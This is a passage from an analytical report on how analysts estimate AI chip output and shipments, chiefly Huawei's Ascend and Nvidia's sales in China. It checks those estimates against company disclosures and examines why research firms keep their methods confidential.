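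SemiAnalysis's forecast was therefore a reasonable estimate of how many 910Cs Huawei could make with Chinese HBM, but a poor guide to how many Ascends it would make. Patel and colleagues dismissed slower types of memory as unsuitable for the leading language models or for running models at scale. But Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a query, when the chip processes the user's input and memory bandwidth matters less.

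The new chips are also weaker. A 950PR has about half the computing power of an H100, while a 910C has about 80%. By Epoch AI's figures, the number of Ascend chips rises by 88% from 2025 to 2026, but their combined computing power rises by only 66%, from 530,000 to 880,000 H100-equivalents.

IDC's half-year figure may not fit Epoch AI's breakdown. Even if Huawei had shipped its entire 2026 supply of 910Cs by the end of June, which Epoch AI estimates at 430,000, the other 142,000 chips in IDC's count would have to be 950PRs that shipped early, other models, or chips left over from 2025. If few 950PRs had shipped by then, Huawei must have had more foreign memory than Epoch AI thought. The press reports of IDC's count don't break it down by model.

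In April 2026, DIGITIMES forecast that Huawei would account for more than half of the 2.123 million high-end accelerators it expects from Chinese companies that year, or at least 1.06 million. Whether this agrees with Epoch AI's estimate depends on what DIGITIMES counts as "high-end". It counts a server as high-end only if it uses HBM. If it applies the same rule to chips, the 950PR doesn't count, and its minimum for Huawei is well above Epoch AI's estimate of 750,000 HBM chips. If the 950PR does count, the two forecasts agree only if Huawei's share is around 70%.

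Huawei's expected revenue supports the higher forecasts. The Financial Times put it at about $12 billion for 2026, which works out to $8,000 per chip if Huawei sells 1.5 million chips and $40,000 per chip if it sells 300,000.

### Four million cards in China

IDC's counts of the whole Chinese market show Nvidia losing market share but still in first place. The 2025 figures come from a Reuters story published in Khaleej Times.

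| Vendor | Cards shipped in China, 2025 | Share, 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 2.2 million | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | about 812,000 | about 20% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | about 265,000 | about 7% | 7% |
| AMD | about 160,000 | 4% | – |
| Cambricon | about 116,000 | about 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 116,000 | about 3% | 4% |
| All Chinese vendors | 1.65 million | 41% | – |

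DIGITIMES counts far fewer Chinese chips than IDC. Its forecast of a 136% increase in 2026 implies about 900,000 chips in 2025, which is 750,000 below IDC's total. IDC's figure for Huawei alone, 812,000, would be 90% of DIGITIMES's total, leaving only about 90,000 for T-Head, Cambricon and the rest. DIGITIMES counts only high-end chips, which must explain part of the gap. But leaving out Huawei's older 910Bs would remove only 150,000 to 200,000 chips, by SemiAnalysis's or Epoch AI's count. DIGITIMES must also have excluded many of the smaller companies' chips or estimated lower sales than IDC did.

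IDC's figure for Nvidia is harder to explain, because Nvidia publishes revenue that outsiders can compare it with. Nvidia's 2026 fiscal year ran from late January 2025 to 25 January 2026, so it nearly matches calendar 2025. edgar.tools' *Segment Information* shows revenue of $19.7 billion from customers based in China and Hong Kong. Divided among IDC's 2.2 million cards, that is $8,900 each, and the actual average would be lower because the revenue also includes gaming and networking products.

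The H20 accounts for only a small part of this revenue. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s between February and April 2025, according to Epoch AI. The US government then required a licence for each sale, and Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold none to China in the following quarter. From August, licensed sales brought in about $60 million, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). At Epoch AI's price of $10,000 to $13,000 per chip, these sales amount to 360,000 to 470,000 chips. If Nvidia sold H20s in January 2025 at the same rate as in the next three months, the calendar-year total rises to 480,000 to 620,000, which is about 1.6 million below IDC's count.

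The gap is widest in the second half of 2025. IDC later reported that Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% to 678,000 in the first half of 2026, so they must have been about 1.2 million a year earlier. Subtracting that from the 2025 total of 2.2 million leaves about a million cards for the second half of 2025. Licensed H20 sales from August would account for about 5,000 of them.

### Where could the other cards come from?

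Nvidia may have sold other products that IDC counts as AI accelerators. TrendForce's *2025 China Market* (2025) discussed the RTX PRO 6000 alongside the H20 as a chip for Chinese customers. The RTX PRO 6000 has slower memory than Nvidia's main accelerators but can still run AI models. Nvidia's China revenue apart from the H20 was about $15 billion, enough for 1.6 million cards at $9,000 each. But the year before, Nvidia already had about $13 billion in non-H20 revenue from China, since analysts estimated that the H20 made up over $12 billion of a $25 billion total. If most of that $13 billion came from products such as gaming cards and most of those sales continued, little of the $15 billion would be left to account for the missing accelerators.

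But Nvidia's revenue is not a firm upper limit. During 2025 the company began to assign revenue by the location of the direct customer's headquarters instead of the goods' destination, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). If a Taiwanese or American server maker bought chips and shipped the finished servers to China, Nvidia would not count the sale as Chinese. It would count a Chinese company's purchase for a data center in Malaysia as Chinese, although the chips never entered China. Server makers may also have delivered chips in 2025 that they bought in 2024.

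Smuggling could explain another part of the gap. Epoch AI notes that the H20 restrictions increased the incentive to smuggle chips. The high end of its estimate of smuggled chips, 1.6 million H100-equivalents, covers both 2024 and 2025. It would fill the gap only if nearly all those chips had arrived in 2025 and IDC had counted them.

IDC's figure of 160,000 AMD cards suggests that its count is unusually broad. Epoch AI considers it unclear whether AMD ever sold its China accelerator in large numbers before the US stopped exports in April 2025. At $10,000 each, the low end of the price of AMD's similar MI300X, the cards would have cost $1.6 billion, about what Epoch AI estimates AMD earned from AI accelerators worldwide in the first quarter of 2025. For both American companies, IDC may have included less powerful cards or cards that reached China indirectly.

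IDC's report on the first half of 2026 did not specify which products made up Nvidia's share, or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nvidia had not replied to a request for comment by publication. Some of the 2026 cards may have been H200s, a more powerful version of the H100. Legis1 reported that the first official confirmation that H200s had begun shipping to China came at a congressional hearing on 14 July 2026.

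Bernstein's estimates fit Nvidia's revenue better. According to MarketScale, Bernstein put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at about 40% in 2025, level with Huawei's, and expected it to fall to 8% by the end of 2026. If those are shares of chips sold, and Bernstein's total for Huawei is 700,000, Nvidia also sold about 700,000. But they may be shares of revenue, which would imply a different number of chips.

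The unexplained cards matter more for China's computing power than the dispute over Huawei. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's computing power. If the 1.6 million cards were no better than H20s, they would add about 240,000 H100-equivalents. If they were H100s, they would add 1.6 million, three times Epoch AI's estimate for all the Ascends of 2025. IDC's count of 2.2 million cards, even if correct, is therefore not enough to calculate China's computing power.

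### How the numbers served both sides in Washington

Americans who want to sell more chips to China tend to argue that Huawei is strong enough to replace Nvidia there, while supporters of export controls usually argue that Huawei can't make enough chips. Both sides have used estimates of Huawei's output selectively.

Kessler's figure of 200,000 suggested that the controls were working, but he warned Congress not to take comfort in it, since China was investing heavily and catching up quickly. Zafar reports in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* that the hearing also covered US efforts to keep chips sold to Gulf countries from going elsewhere.

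Six months later, in December 2025, President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200 to China. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg reported that other US officials had concluded that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, at least ten times Kessler's limit for 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, supported the sales as a way to make Huawei compete with an American product in China. Within days he said China was rejecting the chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

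The officials' reasoning is not public. SMIC could perhaps have made the dies for that many chips, since SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce more than 5 million 910Cs if it had unlimited memory. But memory was limited, and SemiAnalysis expected at most 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. Epoch AI's later estimate for the 910C in 2026 is 430,000. If the officials considered only processor dies, they made the same mistake as an analyst who counted Nvidia's wafers in 2023 and ignored the packaging shortage.

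John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, challenged the estimate in a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 12 December (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He cited SemiAnalysis on China's lack of chips and a TechInsights teardown that had found Taiwanese dies and South Korean memory in the 910C. He doubted that China could make the chip on a large scale by itself, and asked for the evidence behind the H200 decision. The letter gave no estimate of Huawei's output, though it referred to "nearly three million chips" that TSMC had made for Huawei's shell company. These were dies, enough for at most 1.5 million 910Cs.

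The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, published an argument for keeping the controls that depends less on the exact number. It calculated that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026, their combined computing power would be only about 5% of Nvidia's total in the first year and 4% in the second. Epoch AI has since estimated just under 4% for 2026. But the think tank called 800,000 a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, when SemiAnalysis had already published an estimate of 805,000 in September. IDC later counted slightly more. The argument still holds, but the article would have misled readers about what analysts believed.

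SemiAnalysis also takes part in this debate. Patel and colleagues presented their forecast of falling output as evidence that export controls worked, and urged the US to enforce the controls on memory and keep updating them. Nvidia has the opposite interest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says US policy forced the company to hand a Chinese market worth $50 billion to Huawei, and Nvidia told investors that its exclusion had helped competitors win over developers and customers.

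Huawei's account of its AI chips has changed with its position. In June 2025, two days before Kessler's testimony, Reuters reported that Chinese state media had quoted Huawei's chief executive as saying the US was exaggerating the company's achievements in AI chips. By the end of September 2026, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's top executives, was claiming that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), but the company acknowledged that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. Two weeks later, IDC's count still put Nvidia ahead by 106,000 cards for the first half of the year. Huawei would have led if a sixth of the Nvidia cards in that count were not data center accelerators.

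## How the estimates compared with disclosed numbers

Huawei publishes no unit count, so its accounts can't settle how many Ascends it makes. A few other companies have disclosed how many chips they sold or installed, and in some cases analysts had estimated the same quantity:

| Chips | Estimate | Disclosed figure | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, through October 2025, excluding China | Epoch AI: 4.3 million | 4 million | 7.5% too high |
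| Nvidia Blackwell, same period and scope | Epoch AI: 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Amazon Trainium2, end of 2025 | Epoch AI: 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high |
| Amazon Trainium2, end of 2025 | Morgan Stanley, extended below: 1.38 million | 1.4 million | 2% too low |
| Cambricon, sold in 2025 | IDC: about 116,000 | 117,436 of all kinds, perhaps 110,000 of them accelerators | 1% too low or 5% too high |
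| Meta's custom chips | Omdia: about 1.5 million in 2024 | "hundreds of thousands" by March 2026 | at least 50% too high |
| GPUs at xAI's Colossus 1 data center | SemiAnalysis: about 230,000 | more than 220,000 | at most 5% too high |

The size of an error is by itself weak evidence of how well these analysts estimate, because some already knew the disclosed number and others may have got it from the company.

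### Nvidia's Hoppers and Blackwells

In late 2025, Jensen Huang disclosed the Nvidia totals shown in the table (3 million Blackwells, counting packages rather than dies). Epoch AI's revenue-based model overestimates Hoppers and underestimates Blackwells. These errors partly cancel, so its combined total of 6.84 million is only 2% below Huang's 7 million. Its total computing power is about 7% too low, because a Blackwell has roughly two and a half times the computing power of an H100.

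Rounding could explain the Hopper error, since 4.3 million rounds to 4 million, but not the Blackwell error, since Huang's original figure was 6 million dies and the model's is about 5 million. Epoch AI suggests that it may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, or assumed Blackwell prices that were too high. At the model's prices, the 300,000 surplus Hoppers account for about $8.5 billion. Moving that revenue to Blackwell would add only a little over 200,000 chips, and the model is short by 460,000. Lower prices could close the gap, but only if the average Blackwell sold for about $33,000. That is the bottom of the assumed range for the B200, and more than a third of the Blackwells in the model are the more expensive B300.

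The Hopper figure is a weaker test than it looks, because Huang's disclosure was one of the reasons for raising the model's prices. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion, which at $25,000 each would mean 5 million chips. The model uses higher prices. In January 2026 the modelers found a bug that had made prices higher than they intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so they raised their price assumptions and got almost the same total as before, according to the changelog of Epoch AI (2026).

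The 4.3 million estimate is therefore partly fitted to the number it is compared with. The Blackwell prices show no such adjustment, so the 15% error is a better guide to the method's accuracy. That error is still from a favourable case, because the revenue-based method works best for Nvidia.

### Amazon's Trainium2

On 5 February 2026 Amazon announced that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". A month earlier Epoch AI had published an estimate of 2.5 million.

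The disclosure is a little vague. "Landed" could mean delivered or running, and Converge Digest changed the word to "deployed". On the earnings call Amazon said "over" 1.4 million, and the number may describe early February rather than the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests allowing about 10% for the timing, which is far smaller than the error in its own estimate.

Amazon doesn't report Trainium revenue separately, so the estimate started from buildings. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI worked out that two data centers in Project Rainier, Amazon's program to supply Anthropic, held about 1.03 million Trainium2s at the end of 2025. About 714,000 were at New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 at Madison, Mississippi. Two assumed shares then turned this into a total:

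**all Trainium2s = chips at the two sites ÷ the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s**

Epoch AI put the two sites' share of Anthropic's chips at 70% to 85%, based on a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, mostly before the sites opened, was about 15% of its year-end level. It put Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s at 60% to 90%, which it calls a rough guess. The version of this calculation that Epoch AI still publishes gives 1.9 million Trainium2s in total, with a 90% interval from 1.3 million to 2.7 million. For the January figure of 2.5 million to be right, a million chips at the two sites would have to be only 41% of the total.

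Amazon's number shows that something in this chain was wrong, but not which part. If the sites held 1.03 million chips, they had 74% of all Trainium2s, close to the maximum possible under the assumed shares. Amazon would then have had far fewer chips elsewhere than estimated.

Alternatively, the assumed shares may have been about right and the satellite-based chip count too high. Amazon described Project Rainier as a 500,000-chip cluster in its February results, according to Converge Digest. With 500,000 chips at New Carlisle and 320,000 at Madison, the sites would have 59% of Amazon's total, almost exactly what the midpoints of the two assumed shares imply. But Amazon had already confirmed nearly 500,000 chips in October and planned a million by the end of that year, so the February description may have been out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using "over one million Trainium2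 chips", which is compatible with both explanations.

A supply-side forecast that Morgan Stanley made in February 2025 came much closer, at 1.1 million Trainium2s for that year. In SemiAnalysis's chart, 2025 accounts for 80% of the two-year total, so the forecast implies a total of 1.38 million. That is off by 2%, even though the forecast was made a year before the disclosure, compared with 79% for a count of data centers made a month before it.

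Some of that accuracy may be luck. The forecast counted chips at packaging rather than delivery, and the 1.38 million figure combines numbers from two firms. Outsiders know about this forecast mainly because Epoch AI cited it, and other banks may have published less accurate ones that nobody cites.

On 23 March 2026 Epoch AI replaced its Trainium2 estimate with one based on Amazon's number, so the two figures now match. The correction removed about 1.1 million chips, or some 720,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for all the Ascend chips Huawei produced in 2025.

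### Cambricon and IDC

IDC's count for Cambricon is the closest match to a disclosed figure, but it is weak evidence of IDC's accuracy. Cambricon released its annual report on 12 March 2026, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 13)* (2026), and Reuters reported IDC's figure on 1 April. By then IDC could have read the number of units sold in the annual report, or Cambricon could have supplied it earlier.

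The two figures may not cover the same products either. Cambricon's 117,436 units include small chips for devices outside data centers. These chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, and Epoch AI attributes 13,901 units to them that year, which works out to about 470 yuan each. In 2025 they brought in 3.39 million yuan, or about 7,200 units at the same price. Subtracting these leaves roughly 110,200 accelerators, which would make IDC's count 5% too high. If the price had halved, there would have been about 103,000 accelerators, and IDC's count would be 13% too high.

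The 13,901 figure is also uncertain. It is the difference between the 38,943 units Cambricon sold in 2024 and the 25,042 it produced. Epoch AI assumes that everything Cambricon produced that year was an accelerator, although the production figure covers all product lines. Other estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 accelerators shipped in 2024 support that assumption but don't prove it.

IDC's count is closer to Cambricon's total for all products than to the likely number of accelerators. IDC may have started from the company's own total, but its count could equally be an independent estimate with an error of 5%.

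### Meta's chips and xAI's data center

Omdia's December 2024 list put Meta's custom chips for that year at about 1.5 million. Epoch AI reports that Meta said in March 2026 it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA accelerators. Even if that meant almost a million, Omdia's figure for one year was at least 50% higher than Meta's for the whole program. Omdia may have included other chips that Meta designed, or chips that Meta had retired by 2026. If Omdia overestimated, its high figure for Amazon's older chips is also more doubtful. The discrepancy is modest in terms of computing power, because Meta's early accelerators are weak.

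SemiAnalysis did much better on Colossus 1, xAI's first large data center in Memphis. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) estimated that the site had roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s plus about 30,000 Blackwell GB200s. The next year SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, filed to go public. According to PitchBook (2026), the filing confirmed a contract to rent the site, with more than 220,000 GPUs, to Anthropic.

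The estimate for Colossus 1 from SemiAnalysis, which sells its estimates, agrees with a stock-market filing. But the number probably came from xAI, so the agreement may not show that the firm estimates accurately. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the site at 276,000 H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis's mix of chips comes to 275,900 at Epoch AI's conversion rate of 2.53 per GB200. The two estimates almost certainly use the same breakdown, and Epoch AI says that it relies on company statements for the mix of chips at xAI's sites. xAI may therefore be the source of both estimates and the filing.

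### What a few disclosures can show

Companies choose what to disclose and when, so the available tests of the estimates are skewed towards products that sold well. Amazon gave its Trainium2 count after customers had taken all the capacity. Intel told investors in late 2024 to expect 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025. It then seems to have stopped reporting Gaudi revenue separately, and in mid-2025 it disclosed $361 million in related inventory write-offs, according to Epoch AI. An estimate based on Intel's forecast would probably have been far too high, but no unit count has appeared to show by how much.

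Companies can also delete figures before a filing becomes public. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, an early draft said that SpaceX's first two Colossus II clusters had cost $2.7 million per megawatt to build, but the company removed the number from the public version.

Many disclosures use units that can't test a chip count:

- **Money.** Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 commits the company to spending $542 billion to $567 billion on computing and infrastructure, as reported by Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so no single price converts this into a number of chips. In the quarter after its Trainium2 disclosure, Amazon (2026) described its chip business as earning over $20 billion a year, a figure that probably includes its ordinary Graviton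 processors.
- **H100-equivalents.** Tesla reported 120,000 of these for September 2025 without explaining its conversion, as Epoch AI notes.
- **Plans.** In January 2024 Meta said it intended to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year. Omdia later estimated 224,000. Meta never confirmed what it bought, so either Omdia was too low or Meta changed its plans.

The Nvidia errors and the largest Trainium2 error come from an open model, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of the paid ones. Epoch AI relies on analysts' public research and warns that its work is no substitute for the research they don't publish. A firm that knew Amazon's packaging orders might have avoided the 79% error. SemiAnalysis may have had such information, but its public chart can't be tested against Amazon's disclosure because Epoch AI used that disclosure to set the chart's scale.

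There are also too few cases to show that the estimates are reliable. An analyst whose estimates come within 10% of the truth only 60% of the time would still have a 22% chance (0.6³) of passing three independent checks. To show with 95% confidence that at least nine estimates in ten are that close, the analyst would need to pass 29 checks in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Even 29 would be enough only if the errors were independent, and estimates for several chips often share one assumed wafer price or yield.

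Finally, all the numbers in the table come from companies that were willing to publish them. Accurate estimates of those companies' chips are weak evidence that estimates would be accurate for chips an owner is trying to hide.

### What a proper record would need

A fair test requires the analyst to publish an estimate, or lodge it with someone else, before the company discloses its figure, and then to leave the original in place. Epoch AI's changelog partly meets these requirements because it still shows the earlier Trainium2 estimate of 2.5 million, although the dataset now gives 1.4 million. A subscriber who sees only the latest workbook of a paid model can't tell how far earlier versions were off.

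The definition also has to be fixed in advance, including which products count, whether a chip is a die or a package, and whether the date refers to packaging, delivery or first use. Otherwise an analyst can choose the most flattering comparison afterwards, as anyone could with IDC's figure for Cambricon. The date matters for SemiAnalysis's Amazon forecast, for example. Before Amazon's disclosure, SemiAnalysis expected "just under a million Trainium2 in the largest campus". Amazon's figure of 500,000 in February would contradict this only if SemiAnalysis meant that the campus would be full by then.

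Each estimate also needs a range. Without one, readers can't tell whether a 15% error is a failure or about what the analyst expected. Ranges labeled 90% should contain the disclosed figure about nine times in ten. If they always do, they are probably too wide. The record should include every forecast, not only the successful ones, with labels for any numbers that came from the company itself.

Outsiders could run such a test on Cambricon. Bloomberg has reported a company target of 500,000 units for 2026, according to Epoch AI, while IDC's market share figure for the first half of the year implies only about 100,000 accelerators. If IDC publishes a full-year count before Cambricon's next annual report, outsiders can compare the two knowing that IDC did not take its count from the report. According to Khaleej Times, IDC also put Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX at 5%, 4% and 3% of Chinese vendors'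 shipments in 2025, which works out to about 83,000, 66,000 and 50,000 cards. Any unit sales those companies publish would allow further checks.

Huawei accounts for more than half of the total that DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* predicts for the Chinese market in 2026, so even a well-documented forecast for that market may never be checked against disclosed numbers.

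## Why the methods stay confidential

When no company will disclose the true number of chips, readers can judge an estimate only by how the analyst made it. The firms that sell estimates mostly keep their methods confidential. They have some good reasons for this, but they withhold much more than those reasons justify.

### The data are the product

A chip estimate is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy. Investors pay partly to know things that other investors don't, so an estimate loses value as more people see it. Publishing the method would help rivals produce the same estimate.

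IDC's published terms require written permission for any use of its research outside the client's company, and forbid clients to pass it on to suppliers, contractors, investors, customers or reporters. Companies that haven't bought the research can quote only recent press releases and sponsored papers, and IDC still wants to review how they quote them. Paying clients need approval even to quote a press release. IDC (2026) explains that they might take accurate information out of context.

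IDC also restricts how clients can use its figures in public. IDC's *Eligible Research Details* warns that calculations based on IDC data "will likely be refused", as will combinations of separate forecasts. If IDC agrees to a calculation, the client must present the result as its own analysis. These restrictions cover the simplest test of IDC's card count, which is to divide Nvidia's revenue in China by that count.

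IDC restricts custom work even more. A client can pay IDC to size a market the client defines, but can't publish the result. A treaty body that wanted a count of all chips above some level of computing power would probably be buying custom work. It might negotiate better terms, since IDC wrote its current terms mainly for companies that want to quote IDC in their marketing. IDC already makes an exception for lawsuits if a protective order or similar arrangement keeps the data confidential.

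IDC's terms for journalists are much looser. Its *Quotation Guidelines for the Press* ask them only to credit IDC and give the report's name and date, and require approval only for reproducing all or large parts of a document. A chipmaker that quotes an IDC tracker in a press release has to state the period, region and unit of measurement. As a result, the version most readers see can have the least information about what IDC counted.

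Omdia's parent company, Informa TechTarget, also reviews press releases that quote its research. Its *Content Use Rights and Attribution Policy* requires a client that publishes a market share to add that "any reliance on these results is at the third-party's own risk". Readers therefore bear all the risk of error without knowing how large the error might be.

SemiAnalysis negotiates licences case by case. Its customers learn more about its methods than the public does. According to SemiAnalysis' *Frequently asked questions*, buyers of its industry models have access to analysts, and for several models also get a call explaining the methodology. A treaty body could subscribe and ask questions, though hearing an analyst's explanation is not the same as seeing the inputs.

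### Protecting the people who talk

SemiAnalysis bases its research on "analyst networks across the industry", more than 40 conferences a year and a laboratory that takes hardware apart. The people who know the most about chip orders work for foundries, chip designers and server makers, which normally require them to keep such information confidential. A contact who discloses it could lose their job and, in some cases, go to prison.

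A series of US criminal cases that began in 2010 showed how serious the risk is. They centered on Primary Global Research, an expert network that connected investors with industry insiders for paid consultations. Prosecutors targeted the network, its consultants and hedge funds rather than firms that publish chip estimates, but some of the information was the kind that chip analysts want.

The SEC (2011), the US securities regulator, alleged that a supply chain manager at AMD gave the network and its clients internal sales figures from 2006 to 2010 and received $178,850. In charges brought that February, the SEC (2011) alleged that a manager at Dell passed on sales forecasts and the prices and volumes of Dell's purchases from suppliers, and received about $145,000. An analyst today could use purchase volumes like these to work out how many accelerators a server maker was buying.

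An account manager at TSMC pleaded guilty after selling information to Primary Global. Courthouse News reported that he told the court the firm had paid him $200 per conversation without TSMC's knowledge, and that he admitted his information had led to more than $1 million in trading gains. *Admitted insider handed 18-month prison term* (Katz, 2011) put his total payments at over $35,000 in two and a half years. At $200 each, that is about six conversations a month. The judge called this kind of activity "hard to detect, hard to deter" and sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

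According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Three Hedge Fund Portfolio Managers And One Analyst* (2011), a hedge fund manager who kept factory data told a colleague that he had destroyed two hard drives containing "like wafer numbers" and thrown the pieces into several garbage trucks. Supply-side estimates start with wafer numbers.

### How lawful research works

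Another manager in the same case reassured an analyst with the message "We use all mosaic theory". This theory is the usual legal justification for detailed company research in the US. An analyst may combine public facts with non-public details that are too minor to matter to investors on their own, and the conclusion can be lawful to use even if it would move the share price. The SEC explained that the law forbids trading on material non-public information that someone obtained by breaking a duty of confidentiality.

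Suppose an analyst reads in a Taiwanese connector maker's monthly accounts that sales have jumped, hears from an equipment engineer at a conference that packaging lines are busier than in the spring, and sees that a server maker is advertising for night-shift staff. Together these details suggest that Nvidia's output is rising, although none of them would matter much to an investor on its own. If a TSMC employee had given the analyst Nvidia's packaging orders instead, the analyst would have had a better number, but trading on it would probably have been unlawful. The hedge funds' defence was weak for the same reason. Prosecutors alleged that they had received Marvell's quarterly revenue, margins and earnings per share before publication, which are finished results rather than fragments.

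Information from a less reliable source is also less likely to count as material, according to Smartkarma's *Guide for Insight Providers on Material Nonpublic Information*, written for people who sell investment research. A company insider's account of a new contract is probably material, while a competitor's speculation about the same contract probably isn't. An analyst who showed that a figure came from someone with access to TSMC's order book would make the estimate much more credible, but would also provide the best evidence against that person.

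Research firms now have rules meant to keep them within the law. The *Compliance Policy* of Third Bridge, an expert network, forbids its experts to reveal trade secrets, unpublished revenues and margins, or other confidential information about current and former employers. SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices* require staff to get approval for every personal trade and restrict trading in hundreds of AI and semiconductor stocks. A qualified supervisor reviews its research for institutional investors before publication, but not its newsletter. These rules make misuse of inside information less likely, but a customer can't tell from them whether a packaging figure came from a knowledgeable contact or was the analyst's guess.

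Contacts in Taiwan have a further reason for caution. In April 2026 a court there sentenced a former employee of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron to ten years in prison over TSMC trade secrets (Lai and Chan, 2026, *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*). The case concerned manufacturing technology, which is far more sensitive than shipment figures, but it may still deter employees from talking to analysts.

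### Chinese measures against research firms

The Chinese government has acted against research firms themselves. In 2023 the authorities raided the offices of Mintz Group, a US due-diligence company, and Capvision, an expert network. On 9 October 2025 they added the Canadian teardown firm TechInsights to China's unreliable entity list. The listing bars TechInsights from trade with China and new investment there. According to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025), it also forbids people and organisations in China to deal with the firm, which specifically includes transferring data and sensitive information to it. Global Trade Alert, which tracks such measures, lists no end date for the ban.

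TechInsights had helped reveal that TSMC made the dies in Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech*. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, did not mention this when it explained why TechInsights and other companies were added to the Unreliable Entity List. It accused them of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China, and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies, but did not specify which accusation applied to which company. Bloomberg Law's *China Adds More Foreign Entities to Unreliable Entity List* (2025) shows that most of the others were defense and drone companies, though they also included the intelligence firm Recorded Future.

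The ban may do less damage to teardowns than to production estimates. TechInsights can open any Ascend chip it manages to buy, but a teardown shows how Huawei built the chip, not how many it made. To estimate that number, an analyst needs production records or people who know them. These estimates most need explaining, but their sources also most need protection, because even a vague description could put someone in danger. China has only one main maker of HBM, so "a manager at a memory supplier" might narrow the search to a few dozen people.

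### Known methods are easier to evade

Companies and governments can also learn from a published method what to hide. SemiAnalysis says its data center model uses property records, permits, power use, public-records requests and satellite images. An owner who wanted to avoid attention could then buy land through an unfamiliar subsidiary or split one large project into several permits. Huawei did something similar when it ordered wafers from TSMC through a shell company.

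How much an evader gains from learning an analyst's method depends on how hard the signal is to hide. Changing the name on a permit is easy, but disguising a building that uses a gigawatt of electricity is very hard, and falsifying audited revenue is a crime. An analyst loses little by disclosing signals like the last two, but one who relies on a single parts supplier's honest reports could lose that signal as soon as the buyer finds out and changes suppliers.

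Preventing chip owners from fooling the estimates is a fairly weak reason for secrecy today. A commercial estimate rarely harms a chip owner much, so few owners have a reason to fool one. An agreement that limited chips would give them a reason, which would strengthen the case for hiding particular signals.

Companies can exploit published definitions too. Nvidia was able to design the H800 and H20 to stay within US export limits because those limits were public. But a definition in an agreement has to be public, because parties can't comply with a limit they don't know.

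### What openness makes possible

Because Epoch AI publishes its code, anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and see what happens.

Its price for the Blackwell B200 shows how useful this is. The model assumes $33,000 to $42,000. Epoch AI also published a cross-check, which it considered less credible, that put the price at $25,000 to $32,000, based on a production cost of about $6,400 and a gross margin of 75% to 80%. Switching from the midpoint of the first range to the midpoint of the second raises the model's estimate of B200s through October 2025 from 1.6 million to 2.1 million. Adding its 940,000 B300s gives about 3.05 million Blackwells, close to the 3 million that Nvidia disclosed, whereas the published model's total was 15% below Nvidia's figure.

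The match doesn't prove the lower price is right. Cutting the B300's price by the same proportion would raise the total to about 3.3 million, which is too high. Also, the production cost covers only the chip, while Nvidia's revenue includes some server parts. But a reader can find both the possible correction and the objections to it in an afternoon. Openness has already led to larger changes, such as when the TPU estimates were revised after experts commented on them.

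Epoch AI loses less by being open than a commercial firm would, because it gives its data away. But it also depends on proprietary research, especially for Huawei. If every firm published everything, fewer analysts might be paid to collect the information.

Still, a firm can disclose some information without giving away its main product. SemiAnalysis publishes the code and data for InferenceX, its benchmark of how fast different chips run language models. It also says that its paid model of Chinese data centers probably misses projects under 30 megawatts, facilities that governments and companies run for themselves, small edge sites and very early announcements. Knowing this would help a treaty body, because a government's own data centers are among those it would most want to find. The public description of SemiAnalysis's accelerator model doesn't list likely omissions or give error ranges.

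### What users of a closed estimate can't see

Some of the analysts' figures may come from the companies they measure. This could explain why IDC's estimate closely matched Cambricon's sales and SemiAnalysis's closely matched xAI's chip count. Company data can be the best available, but a company may want to look bigger, and IDC lets companies issue press releases about their market shares. IDC's citation rules require clients to name the sponsor when they quote a white paper that a company paid for, but they do not require a similar label for a shipment figure that came from the company itself.

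Analysts may also copy one another, directly or by relying on the same contact. They have a reason to stay close to the consensus, since clients forgive an error that everyone made more easily than one that a single analyst made. Copying reduces the value of having several estimates. If *n* equally accurate estimates have errors with a correlation of *r* between each pair, they contain as much information as this many independent ones:

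**independent estimates = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

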